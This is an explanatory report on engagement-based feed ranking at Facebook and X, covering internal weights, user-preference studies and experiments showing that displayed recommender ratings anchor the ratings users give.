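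Producers could respond to the points system without seeing the points. In his announcement, Mosseri told the owners of Facebook pages that they would lose less of their audience if their posts prompted conversation. He added that live videos got six times as many interactions as ordinary ones. Facebook said it would demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but a provocative article can draw hundreds of comments even if its publisher doesn't ask for any.

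This kind of adaptation changes what is available to everyone, including people whose tastes have stayed the same. Suppose a party publishes ten posts a week, five of them attacks, and one of its followers reads all ten in a chronological feed. If the party switches to eight attacks, she reads eight, even though her preferences haven't changed and no algorithm ranks her feed. On a ranked feed, most of her logged responses to the party would be to attacks, because it posts little else, and the system could infer that she has developed a taste for them.

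Standard product tests are likely to miss this effect. Facebook told Metz that it had run three tests of MSI on some of its users before the launch. Publishers and parties write for their whole audience, so they have little reason to change their posts for a small test group. They start adapting when the company moves everybody to the new formula, and by then no unaffected group is left for comparison.

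Users may also adapt to the ranking. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had changed what it meant to add a friend. In the employee's account, people have little reason to turn down near-strangers because the algorithm hides dull posts. Friend lists then grow, people become less willing to post anything personal, and bad content can travel further. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

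None of this shows that users' political views or tastes changed. One employee's claim that Facebook's incentives had polarised their mother is anecdotal.

### The repeated cuts to the angry reaction

Since 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as worth five likes, because choosing an emoji takes an extra step and seemed to signal a stronger feeling. People can feel strongly about a post without wanting more posts like it. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to show dislike with the angry reaction, although this would have made Facebook show them more of the same. Reactions also mean different things in different countries. An employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

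By 2019, data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed giving different reactions different values. Managers dropped the plan at the last minute and left the weights alone when it came up again later that year. Merrill and Oremus trace the values as follows:

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
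|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first cut, in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| After a further cut, in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Users helped to settle the matter by consistently saying that they disliked angry reactions on their own posts. Public relations also played a part. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

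After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook made other changes in the same round, including no longer counting single-character comments, so it is hard to tell how much the cut contributed.

People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would make up less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. They mattered more on the posts that attracted them. In the invented example, though, the quarrel would still have 1,120 points without any of its 30 reactions, more than double the photograph's score.

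High weights could also make Facebook's other precautions ineffective. If the system classified a post as harmful, it might cut the post's score in half. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that there was no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Those posts would stay at the top of the feed even with their scores halved.

### Removing the downstream credit

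Early tests showed that reducing the downstream credit for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend it to other topics. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," which meant Facebook would judge the change partly by its effect on MSI, the proxy it was meant to correct.

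Facebook's internal proposal *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* shows that some staff wanted to go further because the system failed to recognise many civic posts in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, and so could not remove their downstream credit. The staff proposed a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. One group of users would get a feed with no downstream credit for any post. For a second group, Facebook would slow the spread of posts that were being reshared quickly, and for a third it would demote posts two or more reshares from the original. A fourth group would see no change.

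The proposal states that removing the credit for civic and health posts had "proven effects on misinformation", but doesn't give their size. It lists MSI among the company's "core growth metrics", alongside the number of visits. That label fairly describes how Facebook used MSI by then, but it is odd for a measure of whether people's contact with each other does them good.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

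### Meta's reply

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, disputed journalists' reading of the documents. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that a lot of research had gone into it. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff from the autumn of 2021, repeated that the change was "heavily driven" by research on well-being. The company acknowledged that people who saw more from friends and family would also see more from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but argued that one platform's ranking could not explain the polarisation of whole societies. It said that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and has fallen in some other countries where social media is popular. It added that messaging services with no ranking also carry polarising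 posts.

The argument about whole societies is reasonable, and later sections describe experiments that bear on it. But neither that argument nor the research on well-being refutes the narrower finding of Facebook's own researchers, that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties responded by making more of them. Talking to friends may well be better for people than watching videos alone, but that doesn't make a thirty-point comment a good measure of such conversation.

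### What the 2026 trials and Meta's own pages add

Several American lawsuits over young people's use of social media brought more internal documents into court in 2026. The documents mostly concern Instagram, which Meta also owns, and contain business goals rather than ranking weights. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports on a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". KQ2 reports that a lawyer at a trial in Los Angeles showed a 2022 document with "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

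Meta's executives describe its aims differently. Zuckerberg said in a deposition reported by Fortune (2026) that time spent had been a major goal until some point in 2017 and that the company had since focused on other metrics. In August, Instagram's vice president of product, Tessa Lyons, told a Tennessee jury that Instagram's algorithm is "not tuned to maximize time spent" but to "drive value for people", according to MLex (2026). The 2022 milestones show that Meta was still planning around time spent after 2017. Lyons could still be right about the algorithm, because a company can set targets for time spent without including it in its ranking formula.

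Meta lists many of the proxies it uses for "value" on Facebook, but doesn't publish their weights. Its *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, includes predictions of whether a person will scroll past a post, click through to another website or want to interact with a particular friend. In a longer description of the feed, Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models, some trained on surveys asking whether a post was "worth your time", and that none is a perfect gauge of value. One model predicts how many additional comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which resembles the old downstream credit. Another predicts whether a user's response to a page will encourage its owner to post more of what that user values, so Meta now tries to predict how producers will react to the feed.

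## Two studies of X: what people react to and what they say they want

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, ranks posts with the same kind of points formula as Facebook, but it has published many of the formula's weights. Researchers outside the company have compared the posts that X's ranking selects with what users say they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users about individual posts, and a later team based at Stanford compared posts with the values users hold in general.

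### How X scores a post

X offers two main feeds. The Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows. The For You feed adds posts from strangers and orders everything by predicted engagement. On 31 March 2023 the company published the For You feed's code and, separately, the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement. It kept the trained models and users' data private, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular post, as Narayanan pointed out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

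In the first published list of weights, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The company then revised the list, and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* from Landian News gives the new weight for a reply as 13.5.

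In January 2026 X released a rewritten system, in which a neural network adapted from its chatbot Grok predicts each kind of engagement. Dataconomy reports that X left the weights out of the release, citing "security reasons". Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* thought the rewrite was harder to understand than the old system, even for X's own engineers, because neural networks now make more of the decisions. X disclosed weights again that August. The figures in the last column come from a Business Insider analysis reported in Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*.

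| Action | March 2023 | 2023, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Likes needed to equal one reply | 54 | 27 | 10 |

A reply lost most of its weight over three years but still counted as much as ten likes. By August 2026, copying a post's link earned the most points in Hutchinson's list, about 20, presumably because people copy links to share them.

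The formula also subtracts points based on the predicted chance that a user will choose "not interested". Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, puts the weight for this at −43.2 in August 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. With the like and reply probabilities used in the first section, the cycle-lane quarrel scores 0.027 under the August weights and the wheel-repair post scores 0.010. If the model also predicts a 1-in-2,000 chance of a "not interested" for the quarrel, the quarrel loses 0.022 and drops below the repair post. X's formula therefore gives a stated preference a large weight, but few people tell a feed what they dislike, and the model has to predict it for everyone else.

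X changed the system again in late 2026. In October its owner, Elon Musk, described models that would better predict how long people look at a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained how much weight these predictions would have relative to replies and likes. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that the formula included no such signal, because ranking by how long people pause favours trashy posts that they can't help staring at.

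The other change concerns posts that push people to reply. According to Mick, X labels these posts, and code released after 24 November 2026 passes the labels to the ranking system, which is meant to give labelled posts no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if the rule is live, a post can start a furious argument without asking anybody to reply, and that post would presumably keep its points for predicted replies.

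### Ten posts from each feed

Milli and colleagues collected their data in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its weights, and the study appeared in 2025. They recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions. In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based feed would have shown the person and the first ten from a chronological feed. The participants then rated posts from both feeds in random order.

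Each person therefore served as their own comparison. If one participant readily sees anger and another hardly notices it, that difference affects their ratings of both feeds and largely cancels out. The researchers had also registered the outcomes they would measure and their analysis in advance, which stopped them from picking the most striking results afterwards.

For every post, participants reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated how partisan the post was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how the post made them feel about each side. The table shows the engagement-based feed's average rating minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings vary.

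| What participants rated | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
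| Wish to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random post from the engagement-based feed was angrier than a random post from the chronological one about 63% of the time. For a difference of 0.06, the figure would be about 52%, close to the 50% expected if the feeds did not differ.

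The differences look smaller as raw percentages than they do in the table. Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side. The chronological figures were 52% and 38%, so anger and hostility were already common among the accounts people had chosen to follow. The researchers found the same pattern when they used GPT-4's labels instead of readers' judgements.

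The stated-preference results are the most useful for judging engagement as a proxy. Twitter's ranking greatly increased the time people spent on the service, yet participants only slightly preferred the posts it selected, though for political posts they preferred the chronological selection. If engagement were a good measure of what people want to see, such a large increase should have come with a clearer rise in their ratings.

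The engagement-based feed showed people more posts from the other political side than the chronological feed did, and they came away thinking worse of that side. The other side's share of political posts rose from 11% to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side went from 48% to 50%.

These results have several limitations. The participants were younger than American adults generally and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 41% in a national survey). They rated only the first ten posts of each feed. X has since changed its weights and its model. The engagement-based feed could also include posts from accounts a person did not follow, so the comparison combines the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding posts from those accounts.

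The study may also understate the effect of engagement-based ranking. If writers on X have adapted to it, as the political parties that complained to Facebook said they had, both feeds will contain angrier posts than they would have without the algorithm.

People can feel worse about the other side straight after reading a post without a lasting change in attitude. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting changes by assigning users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. A later section covers this experiment.

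### Sorting the same posts by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then tried an obvious remedy by building a hypothetical feed for each person from the roughly 20 posts they had rated. Each post scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to see more. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random.

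Compared with the engagement-based feed, this one contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political sides. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's opponents, and only hostility towards the reader's own side fell. A left-leaning reader, for example, would lose posts in which conservatives insulted the left but keep posts in which the left insulted conservatives.

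This remedy could therefore make a feed more pleasant while moving it closer to an echo chamber. The researchers also tested a small change: when posts had the same stated-preference score, they put those that didn't express hostility first instead of ordering them at random. This satisfied participants' stated preferences just as well, considerably reduced divisive material and stopped the feed from favouring the reader's own side. Because there are only three possible scores, many posts tie, which leaves a lot of room to improve a feed without going against what people said they wanted.

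The exercise was exploratory, and it was easier than a platform's task because the researchers had each person's actual answer about every post. A platform would have to predict nearly all of those answers from a small number of survey responses. But a platform also has far more than 20 posts to choose from. Half of this small pool came from the engagement ranking, so it may have held few civil posts from the other side that readers would have been glad to see.

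### Comparing posts with people's values

The second study measured what people care about in life rather than their opinion of particular posts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which include humility and hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey that produced a profile of each person's values. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds on the same scale and compared the scores with the profile.

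For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a person's values, favouring them relative to Following. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with, which X treats as a signal to show them more of it. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, said people respond to content "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it." 404 Media put it more bluntly in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), writing that X drives engagement by making users fight in the replies.

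X's published weights fit this explanation well. Under the August 2026 weights, one indignant reply to a post that a user disagrees with counts as much as ten likes on posts that she agrees with.

Comparing the two feeds is not enough to establish the explanation, though. People choose the accounts in their Following feed, and presumably many of those accounts share their values. Adding posts by random strangers would make the feed fit those values less well even if the algorithm did not use replies. The argument therefore also needs the evidence that people engage more with posts they disagree with, which gives a reason to think that the algorithm does worse than a random selection of strangers would.

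404 Media also reports that the effect was stronger for people who call themselves Democrats. The reason is unclear, but it may be that more of the widely shared posts on X now come from the right. A feed that includes posts from strangers would then suit Democrats less well, even if they are no quicker to argue than other users.

According to Stanford HAI's article, the algorithm also gets further from what a person cares about as it gets better at interpreting their behaviour. That may be true, but a comparison of two feeds can't show it. Showing it would require measuring the same people's feeds as the algorithm improved.

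Epstein and colleagues' result seems gloomier than that of Milli and colleagues, whose participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall. The two results are compatible because the studies measured what people want in different ways. Someone who values tolerance may want to read a report about a racist speech even though the speech conflicts with her values, and she may also welcome a funny video that expresses none of them. Other work suggests that ranking by values and ranking by engagement are unrelated rather than opposed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the order of posts under users' chosen values did not correlate with their order in the engagement feed.

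### The model with two selves

In 2022, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan published a model that could explain why people keep responding to posts they say they don't want. Each user in the model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self considers whether the time is well spent and may regret what the impulsive self did. The platform's only aim is to benefit its users, but it can observe only how much they consume.

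In a simplified version, a visit begins with N items that the reflective self finds worthwhile, each bringing a benefit v. Every item also takes time, which the person could have spent on something else worth W. When the worthwhile items run out, the reflective self wants to leave, but each further item has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self to stay. The expected number of these extra items is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). So

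items viewed = N + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = N(v − W) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table sets v at 3 and W at 1.

| Feed | N | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| More worthwhile items | 18 | 0.50 | 19 | 35 |
| More tempting items | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Still more tempting items | 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both raise viewing from 11 items to 19. One nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by almost half, but a platform that only counts items can't tell them apart. So even a company with no interest in advertising revenue could make its users worse off by treating engagement as a measure of benefit.

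In the last row, the visit has become a net loss. If the reflective self decides whether to open the app, the user will now stop opening it, and viewing will fall from 34 items to none. In the model, engagement can therefore rise with each change to the feed until people suddenly quit. Facebook's clickbait experiment, in which activity rose at first and later fell, is at least consistent with this.

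In the model, engagement and benefit rise together if a change raises viewing by adding things the reflective self values and doesn't make the feed much harder to leave. They also rise together if the features that tempt people are the ones that reward them, as they might be on a service that teaches chess through short, satisfying puzzles. Engagement is a poor guide to benefit when the platform has content that tempts people without rewarding them, because an algorithm optimising for engagement will find that content.

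This fits the person who scrolls until three in the morning better than it fits many of the replies on X. Suppose a nurse reads a false claim about vaccines and spends ten minutes writing a careful correction. The next day she may stand by every word and still not want to see more false claims about vaccines. She has nothing to regret and isn't torn between two selves, but the system treats her objection as a request for more.

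The two cases need different fixes. A reminder to take a break might help the scroller, but it wouldn't help the nurse. The ranking would serve her better if it considered what her reply said, or gave all replies less weight.

### Are the survey answers the misleading part?

Someone who defends optimising for engagement could accept all of these findings and blame the surveys. People can tell a researcher that they prefer thoughtful journalism without giving anything up, but watching arguments for an hour takes time they could have spent on something else. On this view, survey answers describe the person someone would like to be, and behaviour is better evidence of what they enjoy. The algorithm's posts did make readers in Milli and colleagues' study a little happier as well as angrier.

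The objection applies more strongly to the study by Epstein and colleagues than to the one by Milli and colleagues. People are more likely to describe their ideals when they fill in a questionnaire about their values than when they are asked whether they want more posts like the one they have just read.

The answers in the earlier study also suggest that many participants were reporting their tastes, including the unattractive ones. Participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, which would be surprising if they were trying to look high-minded. And when the researchers sorted posts by those answers, the amount of hostility towards the other side didn't change. People who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected insults aimed at their opponents as well as at themselves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because contempt for the other side may be respectable among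 a person's friends.

Behaviour is also imperfect evidence, because it depends on what the system shows and, as the first section explained, the same behaviour can come from enjoyment or from a lack of self-control. Survey answers add information that logs lack, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the answers when the two disagree.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared how a small sample of young Americans responded to Facebook posts with what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to respond as they normally would to a mock feed of eight real posts. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality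 ones, but in the mock feed they engaged with both about equally.

The study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one and interviewed only people who did, a final sample of 20 aged 19 to 24. They also defined a gap broadly, counting anybody who engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or less, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. The instructions encouraged a difference too, since people were asked to react instinctively in the first task and to think about an ideal in the second.

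The participants' own explanations are more informative. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many similar posts they didn't want. As with the nurse, the platform treated one response as a lasting taste.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by having participants build a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds put trustworthy sources at the top and resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Choosing for someone else may spare people embarrassment, but it could also make their answers more idealistic, because they are judging what another person ought to see instead of what they want themselves.

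Kim and colleagues' participants built feeds that were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, while sorting by stated preference on X removed most posts from the other side. The change of question may help explain this difference, because a person can sincerely think that a young voter should hear from both parties but want to hear from only one when opening X after work. The choice of posts and participants may also explain some of it, since the researchers deliberately balanced the 15 posts politically and 30% of the participants were independents.

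## Experiments in which a displayed rating changed the viewer's own rating

Behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people want, so YouTube added surveys to its ranking, and Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts on X. But people's answers are also hard to interpret if those people have already seen the system's guess. The film site MovieLens, for example, shows each user the rating it expects them to give a film. After watching the film, the user submits a rating, which the site uses to make its next predictions. If seeing the predicted rating moves the user's own rating closer to it, the preference the system infers partly reflects its own earlier prediction.

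Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates leaned towards the number the wheel had landed on. Most people don't know the correct answer to that question, whereas someone who has just watched a comedy presumably knows whether it was any good.

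### Television programmes and jokes

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory studies to test whether anchoring also affects ratings that people give straight after watching or reading something. The figures here come from an earlier version of the paper in *Proceedings of the RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making*, edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011).

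In the first study, 206 people watched the same little-known sitcom episode and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a rating, either 1.5 or 4.5, that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had made up these ratings and assigned them at random. Some people saw the rating before the episode and others afterwards. The researchers told two of the groups that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

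| How people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

A control group that saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22 stars. The 0.70-star gap in the first row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a single displayed number.

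The gap in the last row is not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that anchoring depends on how reliable people think the system is. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by 0.45 stars, and the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The second study used a real recommender. Each of 197 people rated programmes they knew, and the system used those ratings to pick an unfamiliar programme and predict how they would rate it. The researchers either showed the prediction unchanged, raised or lowered it by 1.5 stars, or left it out. In the third study, 61 people rated 50 jokes to train the system and then read 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers had altered 30 of these predictions by between half a star and one and a half stars to see how the same person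 responded to changes of different sizes. The table gives people's ratings minus the system's original predictions.

| Change to the displayed prediction | Television | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.12 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | | −0.23 |
| None | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| No prediction displayed | +0.14 | −0.04 |

People's ratings of the jokes rose almost linearly with the alteration to the predicted rating, by about 0.35 stars for each star added. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the number closely and others ignored it or moved slightly the other way.

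The effect was smaller for television than the usually quoted figure of 0.35. Dividing the gap between the high and low groups' ratings by the three stars that separated their displayed predictions gives 0.23 in the first study and 0.17 in the second.

Most of the follow-up work comes from the same team. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews their later experiments, which also found the effect for songs. Average ratings from other users shifted people's ratings about as much as personal predictions did, but a list of recommended items without numbers had no detectable effect. The results may therefore not apply to YouTube or X, which don't show people a predicted score. A count of likes may work like an average rating, but that would need to be tested separately.

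No independent repeat of the television or joke studies seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing to an outside check is a 2003 study in which Dan Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People were consistent when they saw no prediction, but when they saw one a star above or below their old rating, their new rating moved in that direction.

### What happens when the ratings go back into the system

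Adomavicius and colleagues use the term *preference pollution* for the effect of a recommendation on the rating a person gives after trying the item. Designers assume that this rating depends only on the person's experience, and the system then uses it as ground truth, both for training and for measuring accuracy.

Suppose that a person would give a film 3.0 without seeing a prediction, that the system displays 4.0, and that people move 35% of the way from their own view to the displayed one. The person submits

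3.0 + 0.35 × (4.0 − 3.0) = 3.35

The prediction was wrong by one star, but the system records an error of only 0.65 stars, so it appears more accurate than it is.

If the system discards the old prediction and displays 3.35 to the next person with the same taste, that person submits 3.12, and the one after submits 3.04. Each round multiplies the error by 0.35, so the error from anchoring alone shrinks quickly. It lasts longer if the system keeps old ratings. The last column of the table assumes that the system keeps the original 4.0 as one rating and always displays the average of all its ratings.

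| New ratings received | Next prediction, using only the latest rating | Next prediction, using the average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 3.68 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.44 |

After ten new ratings, the average is still 3.23, whereas it would be 3.09 if people ignored the displayed number. In this example, anchoring slows the correction considerably but doesn't prevent it.

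The error can become permanent if something keeps renewing it. A shop that wanted to sell more might add a star to every prediction it displayed. If e is the error in the system's own estimate, people see a number that is too high by e + 1, and the estimate stops changing when

e = 0.35 × (e + 1)

which gives an error of about 0.54. The shop would go on recording 3.54 for a film that people would otherwise rate 3.0. Selective exposure, which the next section covers, can also preserve an error, because a film that the system wrongly rates too low may never reach anyone who could correct it.

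*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an experiment on online markets in which early ratings had a lasting effect. When consumers had different tastes, displaying average ratings didn't change their average earnings, but it shifted earnings towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. The experiment was about choosing products, so it doesn't show that seeing a rating pulled anyone's own rating towards it.

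In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (2024), Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius simulated a whole recommender that learns from anchored ratings. Its predictions became less accurate over time, and its simulated users consumed less relevant and less varied items. Larger biases did disproportionately more damage. In an earlier 2022 version, deliberately altering a few items' predictions for a short time had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. These results are worse than in the one-film example, presumably because a rating of one film also affects predictions for others, and predictions affect which films people watch.

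*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes removing this bias from ratings afterwards as "very problematic", most likely because the effect varies so much between users and items. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to remove it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying the prediction and found that graphics biased people less than numbers did, but no design removed the effect. Sites could hide the prediction instead, but people would then lose help in choosing what to watch.

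### The MovieLens field experiment

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) measured how recommendations influence people before they watch a film. The study ran on MovieLens for about six months in 2021, with 1,006 users in the main analysis. MovieLens is non-commercial and doesn't host films, so it has no stake in which ones people watch.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and worked down the list in threes. They randomly assigned one film from each three to be available for recommendation, one for exposure only and one as a control, so the three groups were equally promising for that user. Films in the first group could appear among eight "top picks" on the home page, with their predicted ratings. Films in the exposure-only group could appear in a survey that showed each film's title and poster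 and asked how the user expected to rate it and how certain they were. The survey also included some of the recommended films. The control films appeared in neither place.

Where the experiment had displayed at least one film from a set of three films, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films, by the stricter of two measures of viewing. By the looser measure, the figures were 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. Recommendation therefore added between 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points beyond exposure alone.

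Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra viewing to information, because users learn from a recommendation that the system predicts they will like the film. Some of it may also come from better exposure, since users may see a film several times on the home page, which links to its trailer and synopsis, while the survey showed only a poster. Recommendation raised the share of films whose details page users visited by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%.

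The surveys also tested whether recommendations changed what people believed about a film they hadn't yet watched. On average, recommendations didn't detectably move expected ratings closer to the system's prediction or make people more certain. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for how uncertain people had been beforehand. For someone at the top of the uncertainty scale, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

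A shift of 0.055 stars is very small and would account for hardly any of the extra viewing, since people in the same data were roughly one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. The surveys probably understate the change in beliefs, though, because people persuaded by a recommendation to watch a film no longer had an expectation to report. A new version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers.

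### A changed report, belief or taste

The MovieLens experiment shows that recommendations change behaviour. It also gives some evidence that they change beliefs, but little evidence about whether they change tastes. If a woman who loves heist films learns from MovieLens that an obscure film is good, she will be more likely to watch it, but she still wants the same things as before and only knows better where to find them.

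The laboratory studies show that displayed ratings changed the ratings people gave. A number shown after the episode had nearly as much influence as one shown before it. Since the later number could not have affected how much people laughed during the episode, this suggests that most of the change happened when they chose their rating. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest additional effect on the experience of watching.

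The changed ratings reflected more than careless clicking. In a later experiment by the same team, people named their own price for songs, and each star added to the displayed rating raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Their answers cost them money and were in cents, so they couldn't simply copy the number of stars. But a price named a minute after seeing a rating doesn't show that the person will want similar songs next month.

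To detect a preference shift, researchers would have to remove the displayed rating, wait, and then ask people for their own rating again or see what they choose. Adomavicius and colleagues say researchers have hardly studied whether the effect persists after delays of a day to a month.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

The worked example has so far assumed that the person had a true liking of 3.0, but many psychologists doubt that people usually have such a number in advance. They think people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever comes to mind, including the wording of the question and any numbers nearby. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic set out this view in the collection *The Construction of Preference* (2006). The 2013 study adopts it and describes the displayed rating as an anchor for a "constructed preference".

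If that is right, the 3.0 is the rating that the person would give on a screen without a prediction. The labels on the stars and the jokes that came before influence that rating too. "Pollution" is then a slightly misleading word, because it implies that a clean preference existed first. Designers still have a good reason to keep the prediction off the screen, because a system meant to learn from people gains nothing by collecting its own guesses, even if the answers it gets instead are also partly constructed.

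However, people do have some preferences before anyone asks about them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied 551 cases in which MovieLens members guessed how they would rate an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Members might have stuck to their guesses to be consistent, so the researchers also looked at films that members had rated years earlier and later reported as unseen. Guesses about those films correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced. Some members may have partly remembered the films, but the result is hard to explain if tastes appear only when somebody asks.

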